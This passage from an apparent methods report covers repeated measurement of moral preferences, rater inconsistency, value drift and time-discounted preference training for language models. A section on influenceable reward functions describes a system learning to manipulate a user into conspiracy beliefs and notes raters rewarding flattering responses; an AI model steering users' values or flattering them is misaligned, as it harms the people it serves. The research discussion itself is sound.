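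In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with eight features and up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions and 132 completed all five. Each session again had 60 pairs, with six pairs appearing twice in every session. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair, and was highest where each patient had several advantages over the other. The people who dropped out or failed attention checks may have been less careful than those who stayed, in which case these figures are too low for the general public.

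An instability of 20% is also closer to guessing than it looks, because someone who tosses a coin each time will usually still give one answer more often than the other by chance. Over six presentations, the number that a participant with three sessions saw, a coin-tosser would depart from their most common answer only 34% of the time on average. Over the 20 presentations in Study Two, the figure would be 41%. Comparing instability across studies therefore requires checking how often each question appeared.

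### Changes of mind or slips?

Both teams also asked whether people's way of deciding had changed. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each of a person's sessions and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, against 73.4% for models of two different people. The gap is small, but the comparison understates how much people resemble their past selves, because each session's model learned from only about 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people learned from all of each person's sessions.

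Boerstler and colleagues also simulated participants who applied one fixed rule without error. Models of each simulated participant's separate sessions agreed on 88.6% of pairs, so more than half of the disagreement within real people could come from having so little data. Agreement for real people was nine points lower, which the researchers took as evidence that people changed how they decided. The gap could equally come from slips, since a person who keeps to one rule but sometimes misapplies it will also produce models that disagree. A simulation with slips at the observed rate would be a fairer comparison.

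Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median on two measures, the stability of answers to repeated pairs and the stability of the fitted models. This gave four types:

| Answers | Model | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also simplified, but started with more features |
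| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, and gave them different weights in different sessions |

Models trained on one person's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the last of these four types than for the first. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points, but it made errors more often for all four types.

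The evidence that the last type changed their minds is less clear. Keswani and colleagues report that this group's "model shift" rose strongly from session to session, but they defined it as a running total of squared changes, which can't fall and would rise from noise alone. A better sign is that two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was only −0.12. In three of four tests, models for the last type also made more errors as time passed since training. Something probably changed over those days, but it could have been tiredness with the task.

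The first two types raise a different problem, because someone who relies more and more on one feature may have discovered what matters most to them or may just want to finish the survey. A system should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which from choices alone, even over several sessions.

### Ratings of AI systems

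Few datasets for training language models record anyone's answer to the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two that contain some repetition, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers called two ratings by the same person inconsistent if the prompts were similar and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. For the median rater, the share of inconsistent pairs was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

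The PRISM rate is hard to trust. A robustness check in the same paper, using the same similarity threshold, found inconsistency in 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. The search also matched prompts, although people in PRISM rated responses. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs contained the same response, and giving different scores to different responses isn't inconsistent. The 15-point threshold also matters. In a wider set of PluriHarms pairs, the inconsistent share fell from 37% to 15% when the researchers required a difference of twice the rater's own standard deviation.

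That leaves 44 pairs in which the prompt, response and model were identical. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes in doing the task, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. They selected these pairs because the scores differed, so the 44 can't show how common such swings are. The pairs also reveal little about values, since only four involved ethical or political content.

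PluriHarms included seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for these differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other version. The average for that pair also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7, so raters may have seen a real difference between the two requests. A pair about security research is stronger evidence that individual raters were inconsistent. Its averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3), which hid the fact that 22.2% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart.

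In the paper, removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The raters who remained gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The analysis measured consistency without repeating questions, by comparing how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much a random set of that person's scores varied. A careful rater who distinguishes mild prompts from grave ones within a theme will look less consistent than one who marks them all as very harmful. That alone could make "consistent" raters seem stricter. In the paper's appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Without a comparison with random halves, it's unclear how many of these changes were due to chance.

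Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections:

- Richer statistical models could absorb the noise. They reply that a single noise term can't separate answers with no information from answers that depend on the wording, and that the inconsistency leaned towards milder verdicts. The second point rests on the doubtful measure above.
- Errors might average out over many raters. This works for random slips but not for effects of wording that push most people the same way.
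- Raters might simply not be paying attention. The researchers answer that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and depended on the type of content.
- The problem may be too rare to affect trained models, or human ratings may become less important. They accept that both are possible. They also leave open whether filtering or reweighting the ratings would produce a better reward model.

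A small retest of identical material avoids some of these difficulties. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair drew on stored information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons that difference could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which lowered agreement even though they had not switched to the other response. Even so, 68% is low for questions that people had chosen to ask and answers written for them personally.

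### Separating noise from change

A collector can estimate how many people changed their position by repeating questions both within a session and between sessions. The kidney studies used this design in Study Two and in the larger version, but their main instability figures pool all of a person's answers. To keep the two sources apart, the collector needs two disagreement rates for questions with two options:

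- D_w is the share of repeated questions that get different answers within one session.
- D_b is the share that get different answers in two separate sessions, comparing one answer from each.

Suppose nobody changes position during a session, so D_w measures slips and guesses. Between sessions, a share s of people truly switch. Those who don't switch disagree with their earlier answer at the rate D_w, as before. Those who do switch give a different answer unless a slip hides the change, so they disagree at the rate 1 − D_w. Together,

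$$D_b = (1-s)\,D_w + s\,(1-D_w)$$

and therefore

$$s = \frac{D_b-D_w}{1-2D_w}$$

For example, suppose people give different answers to 25.5% of repeats within a session and 40.2% of repeats a week apart. The within-session figure corresponds to a slip in 15% of answers, since 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255. Then s = 0.147/0.49, or 30%. Treating the full 40.2% as changed minds would overstate this share, while subtracting the within-session rate from it would give about 15%, half the true share.

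The estimate assumes that people answer the second time without remembering their first answer. If some remember and repeat it, D_w will be too low. A measured D_w of 15% instead of 25.5% would raise the estimate from 30% to 36%. The method also assumes that slips are equally common in both sessions and unrelated to who switches. If people who slip more also switch more, the estimate will be too low, because their slips hide some of their changes. When D_w approaches 50%, the denominator approaches zero and answers are close to random, so they can't show whether a position has changed.

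The formula also counts a passing mood as a switch if it lasts for a whole session. A third session can help to distinguish such moods from lasting changes. If 30% of people changed their position for good between the first and second sessions and nobody changed afterwards, disagreement between the second and third will return to 25.5%. If the 30% reflects moods that come and go independently, disagreement will stay at 40.2% for every pair of sessions. If people keep changing their positions, disagreement will tend to grow with the time between sessions.

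Such estimates need a fair number of repeats. With 100 independent pairs of answers for each rate, the 95% interval around the 30% would run from about 9% to 51%, and with 400 pairs for each, from about 20% to 40%. Answers from the same person aren't independent, so a real study needs more pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in different sessions. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random. It is not enough to rank people by consistency, because with 20 repeats an agreement rate of 80% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. For more important datasets, they suggest asking people to redo 20–30% of the items after one or two weeks.

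### Other questions worth adding

Exact repeats show that answers vary but not why. Other checks point to particular causes:

| Check | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The same question in different words | The answer follows the wording | A constructed preference |
| The same options in a different order | The person keeps choosing the first, or the one on the left | Little effort, or an effect of position |
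| A "no opinion" option | Many people choose it | Non-attitudes |
| A request for reasons | The reasons change along with the answer | Different considerations came to mind, or the person learned something |
| Several questions about one value | The answers don't fit together | No general view, or a view that depends on context |
| A question with an obvious answer | The person gets it wrong | Inattention or a misunderstood task |

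A reworded question must keep the same content. Asking whether a response is "accurate and complete", for example, differs from asking whether it is accurate. Order is easier to vary, but the collector should store the order each person saw. The kidney studies shuffled the order every time, which made repeats harder to recognise, but position may have caused some of the instability they found. Comparing repeats in the same order with repeats in a different order would show how much.

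A "no opinion" option is easy to add, and without it, people who have no opinion have to invent an answer. Some people will choose it to save effort, so the collector should offer it to a random half of participants and compare the two groups. "No opinion" should also be separate from "both are equally good", because someone who is indifferent between two patients may have a stable view and still give different answers on different days.

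Reasons are most useful when an answer has changed. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out the inconsistency to participants whose answers vary. A researcher could show the student that she chose the shift last week and her grandmother this week, and ask whether she learned something, changed her mind or had no strong view. This should come after all the repeats, since people who know their consistency is being checked may start to repeat their earlier answers. Her explanation might also be made up on the spot, but a researcher can check a specific reason, such as a letter from the bank.

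### Stable answers can still mislead

Repeating a question does not reveal errors that a person makes every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three people who rate how "helpful" responses are. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and the third practical. Each may answer consistently, and a model would treat their disagreement as a difference in values. Researchers can detect this by asking people what they took a question to mean, or by looking for questions that two groups answer differently even though they agree on related ones. Repetition also fails to reveal a stable false belief, such as the student's expectation of another shift next week.

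High consistency can be a sign of a crude method. A participant who looks only at which patient drinks less will give the kidney to the same patient every time, while one who weighs eight features will sometimes change their mind. Keswani and colleagues found that people who used more features gave less stable answers. A collector who deletes the least consistent participants may therefore remove some of the most thoughtful ones as well as those who were guessing. It is safer to remove only people who fail the obvious questions and to publish the repeated answers so that later users can choose their own weights.

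## Collecting again as values change

Someone who gives the same answer for two weeks may give a different one ten years later, so a dataset that was accurate when collected can go out of date. How soon this happens depends on which values it covers, how old the participants are, and whether the change takes place within people or between generations.

### How fast values move

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, used a Dutch *panel*, a group of people who answer the same survey repeatedly. They analysed 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who answered all seven waves between 2008 and 2020. They scored each person on nine of Schwartz's values relative to that person's own average, so a rise in one score has to come with a fall in others.

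Participants mostly kept their places relative to one another. The correlation between their rankings, averaged over the nine values, was 0.53 between 2008 and 2009 and 0.44 between 2008 and 2020. Rankings from waves three years apart agreed about as well as those from waves one year apart, so most of the disagreement was already present after a year and probably came from noise. If all of the one-year disagreement was noise, people's underlying rankings correlated at about 0.44/0.53, or 0.83, over 12 years.

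On that assumption, noise made up 0.47 of the variance in a single survey's scores, while people's values drifted by an average squared distance of only about 0.18 over 12 years. An old record of one person's values would then be wrong mainly because it was noisy from the start. Averaging over 1,000 participants cuts the noise variance a thousandfold but doesn't reduce a change they all share, so averages can go out of date long before individual profiles do.

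Some values changed much more than others. The figures below are calculated from the growth model of Leijen and colleagues, for women without higher education. They show the change over 12 years as a fraction of the standard deviation across people at the start.

| Value | Millennials (born 1980–1992) | Baby boomers (born 1946–1964) |
|---|---|---|
| Security | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Universalism | +0.6 | +0.2 |
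| Self-direction | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Benevolence | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Hedonism | +0.3 (not significant) | +0.1 |
| Achievement | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Conformity | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Power | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Stimulation | −0.7 | −0.2 |

The Millennials column is based on only 106 people. The survey also measured power and stimulation with one item each, "social recognition" and "an exciting life", so the large falls in both may reflect the wording of those items as much as a change in the values. Even so, a collector who can't repeat every question has some reason to ask young adults about security and stimulation more often than older people about conformity.

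Other panel studies also find that adults' values change slowly, though their findings differ on when the change stops. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people in their twenties and found correlations of 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. These are higher than the Dutch figures, perhaps because the questionnaire was different. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found in two long German panels that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* reports that self-interest and materialism decline with age, and that such values are nearly as stable over three years as personality traits.

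### People, generations and questions

The average answer to a question can change because people change their minds, because younger people replace older ones, or because the question now means something else. Researchers collecting data need to know which happened, since only a change of mind means that a person's old answers no longer describe their values.

Generational replacement alone can change public opinion substantially. If 60% of an older generation support a law, only 10% of new adults do, and 2% of the population is replaced each year, support falls by about nine points in ten years without anyone changing their mind. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) describes a real case of rapid change. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the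 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, dropped the question. This saved interview time, but the survey could no longer detect a reversal.

Kiley and Vaisey tested whether individuals change in lasting ways. In their *settled dispositions* model, each person has a fixed tendency, and events move the answer only temporarily. In their *active updating* model, each change becomes the new starting point. Suppose the student rates the importance of tradition at 2 in one wave and 4 in the next. If her disposition is settled, the best prediction for the third wave is the average, 3. If she has updated, it is 4. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two models in one equation:

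$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,[\varphi\,y_2 + (1-\varphi)\,y_1]$$

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the answers in the three waves, α is a constant and β measures how well earlier answers predict the third. The weight φ is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and moves towards 1 if people update.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, each asked of the same people three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. Overall, the results fitted settled dispositions better. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and somewhat more common for public behaviour and high-profile issues than for private attitudes.

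This is good evidence that most changed answers don't last, but it doesn't rule out value drift. Measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5, so the test understates updating. If everyone's views shift by the same amount, the constant α absorbs the shift and φ doesn't reflect it. Four years is also a short period. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) contrasts the stability found in short panels with growing evidence from longer ones that people change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that this debate has focused on whether people change and should instead focus on how much.

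Separating ageing from history is harder still. A person's age equals the current year minus the year of birth, so if a score depends on all three through

$$\text{score} = a \cdot \text{age} + p \cdot \text{year} + c \cdot \text{birth year}$$

then adding any number k to a and c, and subtracting it from p, leaves every prediction unchanged. A panel shows how much people changed, which is a + p per year, but not how much of that came from growing older. Something outside the data has to settle the division, such as a second country with a different history.

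Whether values appear to differ mainly between generations or to change within people can depend on the analysis. Leijen and colleagues concluded that adults' values differ mainly by generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used the same panel but a larger sample of 10,860 people. They found few generational differences, and change within people that continued until late adulthood. Until someone reconciles these findings, a collector shouldn't assume that older participants' answers will stay accurate.

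A change in how people understand a question can look like a change in their values. If people who answered "Should a computer give medical advice?" in 2010 pictured a search engine, and people today picture a chatbot, a higher share of "yes" needn't mean that anyone now cares less about safety. Keeping the wording identical doesn't solve this, because the same words now bring a different thing to mind. A collector can ask a sample of participants what they pictured, and can add some questions that describe the case in full. When a question needs new wording, giving the old version to a random half of participants for one wave shows how much of the change in answers comes from the wording.

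### Working out a schedule

How often to collect depends on how quickly an estimate loses accuracy. A simple model treats drift as a series of random steps that add variance q each year. An estimate that starts with variance V₀ then has variance

$$V_t = V_0 + qt$$

after t years. When a new wave with variance R arrives, the best weight for it, and the variance of the combined estimate, are

$$w = \frac{V_t}{V_t+R} \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{new}} = \frac{V_t R}{V_t+R}$$

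If an estimate of how much the student values security has a variance of 1 that grows by 0.5 a year, its variance is 3 after four years. If a new wave also has a variance of 1, it gets a weight of 0.75 and the old estimate gets 0.25. The combined variance is also 0.75, slightly lower than the new wave's variance of 1. If the old estimate's variance had grown by only 0.05 a year, it would be 1.2 after four years, and the new wave would get a weight of 0.55.

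The collector sets a limit on the variance and schedules each new wave for when the variance reaches it. If the limit is 2 and the variance grows by 0.5 a year, the second wave is due after two years. That wave reduces the variance to 0.67, so the third is due 2.7 years later, and later waves follow at the same interval. If the variance grows by 0.05 a year, the second wave isn't due for 20 years.

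The collector can estimate the drift rate from the data. The average squared difference between two answers from the same person is 2R + qt, where R is the noise in one answer, q is the drift rate and t is the number of years between the answers. If the average is 2 for answers a few days apart and 4 for answers four years apart, then four years of drift added 2, so q is 2/4, or 0.5. Without the short-term repeats, the collector would attribute the whole 4 to drift and conclude that values were changing twice as fast as they are.

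Such a calculation doesn't justify waiting 20 years, because the drift rate can change. Leijen and colleagues list war, economic crisis and pandemics among the sources of value change that Schwartz identified, along with physical decline and life events such as leaving school or becoming a parent. A small yearly check on the values that change slowly would give some warning of a faster drift. An extra wave after a major event is worthwhile, but it needs a follow-up some months later, since the first answers may reflect a passing reaction. The model also assumes that changes accumulate. Where people return to a settled disposition, the variance stops growing and the intervals from the formula are too short.

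*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving people a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals and sampling more heavily the values that past surveys, news and social media show to be changing fastest. Repeating the same prompts makes the rounds comparable, but a fixed set can't cover dilemmas that arise after it is written. It therefore makes sense to keep a core of fixed prompts and update the rest each round, with a few questions about every value, including those that have never changed.

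### Four ways to collect again

| Design | What it detects | What it misses | Dropout and cost | Consent and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cross-sections: new people each time | Change in the population, including new generations | Who changed | No dropout; pays for recruitment every time | Consent once; no need to link a person's answers over time |
| Panel: the same people each time | Change within people | New generations, unless the collector adds them | Loses people steadily; must pay to keep in touch | Needs lasting identities and renewed consent |
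| Rotating panel: each person stays for a few waves | Both, over a few years | Slow change within one person | Less dropout per person; regular recruitment | Identities needed only for a limited time |
| Continuous logging | Sudden changes and their timing | Reasons, beliefs and life away from the device | Cheap per record; software and storage need upkeep | Most intrusive; includes people who never agreed |

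A panel measures change more precisely than separate samples because each person is compared with themselves. If answers from two waves correlate at 0.53, as in the Dutch data, then 1,000 people asked twice measure a change in the average as precisely as two separate samples of about 2,100 each. However, a panel becomes less representative as people leave. Of the 6,700 people who answered the Dutch values survey in 2008, 24% answered every wave, a loss of about 11% a year. To finish with 1,000 people who had answered every wave, a collector would have to start with about 4,200. Those who stayed were on average nearly four years older than the original sample and slightly more educated. The kidney study lost most of its participants over five sessions, so heavy demands on participants may affect dropout more than the number of years.

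Being in a panel can also change people. Kiley and Vaisey note that repeated questions may lead participants to form firmer views or look for information, and that others may repeat old answers to seem consistent. A rotating panel lets the collector check for these effects by comparing newcomers with people in their third wave who answer the same question in the same month. The General Social Survey ran three overlapping panels of this kind before discontinuing them in 2014. A rotating panel, with a small group kept on for longer, is probably the best compromise for most value datasets.

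Consent is more difficult when collection is ongoing. A student who agrees at 20 to share her choices can't know what a company will be able to infer from them when she is 30, or who will own the company by then. Asking her again at each wave of collection, and explaining any new uses plainly, takes little effort. Her right to withdraw should cover the stored records, and the collector should tell her at the start what will happen to models already trained on them, since deleting a record doesn't remove its influence from a model.

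Long records are hard to anonymize. Twenty yes-or-no answers have about a million possible combinations, and a second wave multiplies that number by another million. Some combinations will be unlikely, but a few years of answers could single out most people, even without a name. Changes can also be sensitive, since a record may show that someone lost their faith or became ill. Collectors should keep identities in a separate file, store dates no more precisely than the analysis needs, and limit who can see an individual's full history.

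Continuous logs also contain information about other people. The student's messages about her grandmother's health are partly her grandmother's business, but her grandmother did not sign the consent form. Logging for one week in every quarter would cover four seasons with about 8% of the recording, but would miss sudden events in the other weeks. Participants also need a visible way to pause the log. The collector should record when they pause it, because people may pause most often when their values are in conflict.

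### Training on data of different ages

Training on comparisons collected at different times requires a rule for how much weight to give the older ones. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for language models. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairwise comparisons without first learning a separate reward function. Ordinary DPO gives a comparison from five years ago the same weight as one from yesterday.

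Their version, non-stationary DPO, uses a *dynamic* Bradley–Terry model, in which the score r(x, a, t) of response a to prompt x also depends on the time t. Training estimates the scores at the present time T by minimising

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i,T)-r(x_i,a'_i,T)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, aᵢ is the preferred response in comparison i, a′ᵢ is the other response and tᵢ is the date. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of older comparisons. With a discount of 0.95 a month, a comparison keeps 54% of its weight after a year and 9% after four. The weights can never add up to more than 20 months' worth of data, however long the archive is. In the student's case, where the old estimate deserved a third of the weight of the new one after four years, the matching monthly discount would be about 0.977.

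Son and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained model falls short, for a simplified class of models. The limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, while standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences don't change. To halve the limit therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four. The proof sets the discount at

$$\gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

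where B is an upper bound on the total drift, d the number of parameters and T the number of time steps. With ten parameters, 100 steps and a bound of 2.5, γ comes to 0.95. The proof assumes that somebody knows B and that every time step has some data. Two large surveys several years apart wouldn't satisfy the second condition, and scraped comparisons often lack the date on which a person made the judgement.

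The experiments with Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, all used simulated drift over 100 time steps. In one, one reward model labelled the earlier comparisons and another labelled the later ones. In another experiment, the preferences moved gradually from those of American survey respondents to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The non-stationary method predicted the final country's preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods. Adding the date to each prompt didn't help much. When the switch between reward models was late and strong, the gap between the non-stationary method and ordinary methods was as much as 20 points.

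These switches were much more drastic than the drift in the Dutch panel. If the labels change at step 81 and 90% of them reverse, about 72% of the training labels are out of date, so a method that ignores time learns the wrong preferences. Son and colleagues report that the two methods performed about equally when no more than 70% of labels reversed. Accounting for time also did no harm when nothing changed, so it is a reasonable precaution, but it is unlikely to bring gains of 20 points after a few years of ordinary value drift.

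Reducing the weight of old data is a mistake in several situations:

- People return to a settled disposition. A φ of 0.5 in the equation of Kiley and Vaisey means that a four-year-old answer is as useful as a two-year-old one.
- The old data contain rare contexts. If the only records of bereavement are six years old, a monthly discount of 0.95 leaves them with 2.5% of their weight, and the model has to fall back on what people want in ordinary weeks.
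- Values follow a cycle. The student's last exam week, a year ago, is a better guide to the next one than last month is.
- The participants changed and their values didn't. If recent data come from younger users, the remedy is to weight people by their share of the population.
- The system itself influenced the recent answers.

Discounting all older answers at the same rate is also crude. Estimating a separate rate for each value from repeated questions would let answers about conformity count for longer than answers about stimulation.

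### Nine centuries of text

Panels cover decades at most, but some moral changes take much longer. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. They trained a small and a large version of Llama 3 on each century's texts, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past. They then used 5,104 questions to place each model on 19 dimensions of morality and worldview.

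The researchers used these models to set three tasks for AI training methods:

- *Follow*: keep up with values as they change from century to century.
- *Predict*: get close to the values of later centuries before seeing them.
- *Coevolve*: do well when people also learn from the AI system. The researchers simulate this by training the model that stands in for people on the system's output.

One family of methods retrains on each century's preferences as they arrive. Another extends the past trend and trains on the preferences it forecasts. Forecasting did not clearly do better, even on the prediction task. When combined with DPO, the best retraining method scored 31.7 on that task and the best forecasting method scored 31.3. With an older training method based on a separate reward model, forecasting scored higher, 29.5 to 23.3. Some forecasting runs damaged the model so badly that it stopped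 following instructions. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

The data are the larger problem. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and over 99.9% of the text is in English. Most people in the thirteenth century left no writing at all, so the early models were trained on the writing of a narrow group. With nine time steps, a smooth trend can fit by chance. The scoring also rewards closeness to later centuries, which in effect assumes that later values are better. ProgressGym is useful for testing whether a training method can handle changing values, but it can't replace asking living people again.

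### When the system changes the values it learns from

A system that people use every day may cause some of the drift in their values, but all these methods treat drift as independent of the system. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model changed users' views. If a year of recommendations makes the student more interested in celebrity gossip, new data will show that she now likes gossip, and a model updated on that data will recommend more of it.

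Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this formally. They add to the usual environment a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The probability

$$T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$$

then covers both what the system's action a does to the world, which moves from s to s′, and what it does to the person, who moves from θ to θ′. The same event can therefore be good under one θ and bad under another, and there may be no behaviour that is best under all of them.

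In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. Over H steps the total is 100 × (H − 2), so if there are three or more steps, a system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each step does best by converting him. The system manipulates Bob because each action is scored by the values he has at the time, even though no one programmed it to manipulate him.

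Using only Bob's earliest recorded values isn't safe either. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the data were collected, the system would keep him one and draw him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues add that retraining at intervals may not solve this, because Bob would ask again for what he has learned to want. Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some of its incentives to influence him, but it can create others, such as an incentive to use clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later.

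Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A system influences a person if the course that θ takes with the system differs, in its probabilities, from the course it would take if the system did nothing. A dataset that is meant to detect this needs three things that ordinary collection leaves out:

1. *Answers from before exposure.* Nobody can collect these afterwards, so the first wave has to come before people start using the system.
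2. *A log of exposure.* It should store what the system showed each person and when, since two users of one product may see very different things.
3. *An unexposed comparison group.* Their changes show what would have happened anyway, provided that chance decided who was in which group.

Suppose support for some policy rises from 40% to 55% among users and from 41% to 47% among people kept off the system. The system's estimated effect is 15 − 6 = 9 points. With 1,000 people in each group and a correlation of 0.5 between waves, the margin of error is about 4.4 points. Without the second group, an analyst could have attributed all 15 points to either ordinary drift or the system, depending on what they expected.

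People who choose not to use a system differ from those who do, so they make a poor comparison group. Even a randomly assigned group can become contaminated, because its members talk to users and read what the system helped to write. The estimate of the system's effect will then usually be too small. As use spreads, unexposed people become hard to find, which is another reason to recruit them before release. Keeping them off a helpful product for years may also be unfair, so delaying access for a few months may be the most a collector can reasonably ask.

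### Which period's values should count

Suppose all this data exists and shows that the student wanted one thing at 20 and another at 30. A system still needs a rule for which preference to serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, and the last column of the table below adds to their comparison what each rule would require of a dataset.

| Whose evaluation counts | Argument for it | How it goes wrong | Data needed |
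|---|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | Rewards making people easier to please | Frequent answers |
| The person at the end | Views tend to get more refined with time | Permits any persuasion that works | Late follow-ups |
| The person at the start | Seems to leave no reason to change anyone | Locks in old values | Answers before exposure |
| The person they would have become without the system | Allows natural growth | Gives up on help to grow further | An unexposed group |
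| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | Rules out influence | May permit little beyond doing nothing | An unexposed group and frequent answers |
| The person now, with no planning ahead | The system can't scheme for later rewards | Still allows clickbait, and limits what the system can do | Immediate answers |
| One chosen version of the person | Some values may be the right ones | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push people away from them | Depends on the choice, for example answers after reflection |
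| Every version the person could become | Acts only if none of them would be worse off than without the system | Often leaves inaction as the only option | Answers from people in each of those states |

Existing data already favour one rule or another. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of language models to the second row, because raters judge a response after reading it and can therefore prefer one that flatters them or hides its mistakes. Recommenders that learn from clicks are closest to the first row. Son and colleagues say their method combines two rules, since it prioritises present preferences and then serves future users a model based on their past ones.

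The third row has a less obvious drawback. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves his initial values would urge him to become a poet and to remain one, even after the life of a poet had turned him into someone who hates it and is miserable.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each rule either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem. They also point out that the same numbers can describe a harmful change or a welcome one. If Bob's story involved a good teacher instead of conspiracy theories, many people would side with his later self. The scores alone don't show whether a change was legitimate, so a dataset has to record how the change happened.

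A collector should keep every wave of answers, with its date, because overwriting old answers with new ones means choosing the latest values. People who explain why an answer has changed can also say whether their earlier self would have approved of the change. The student's score could be the same at 30 whether she cares less about money because she watched her grandmother die or because an app spent years telling her that saving was pointless.

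## Choosing whose values to record

Those rules all concern one person at different ages. A system that serves thousands of people also needs a rule about whom to ask, and the collector has to set it before recruiting anyone. Suppose the student's university commissions a study assistant. The relevant people could be the students who will use it, all students, or everyone it affects, including the teachers who mark work written with its help. The collector can't use a sampling method to decide which group is relevant. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) review 70 works on representing human disagreement in AI systems in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, and argue that anyone who claims success has to state whose preferences define it.

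### Three purposes and the samples they need

A dataset can represent a population in proportion, cover its minorities well or describe each individual, and one sample rarely does all three.

In a proportional sample of 1,000, a group that makes up 1% of the population supplies about 10 people. If half of them support some policy, the 95% margin of error is 31 percentage points, so support in the whole group could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 100 people from the group, which would require a proportional sample of 10,000. Reserving 100 of the original 1,000 places for the group avoids the need for a larger sample, and weighting can then correct the population averages, as with rare contexts. The standard error of those averages rises by only about 4%.

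Reserving places works for a few groups but not for every combination of traits. Five age bands, two genders and four religions make 40 combinations. Even if the collector divided 1,000 people evenly among them, each would contain 25 people and have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Neither sample shows what a particular person values. Even if the student's age group is well represented, its average is a poor guide to her own values, so a system meant to serve her personally needs a good number of her own answers.

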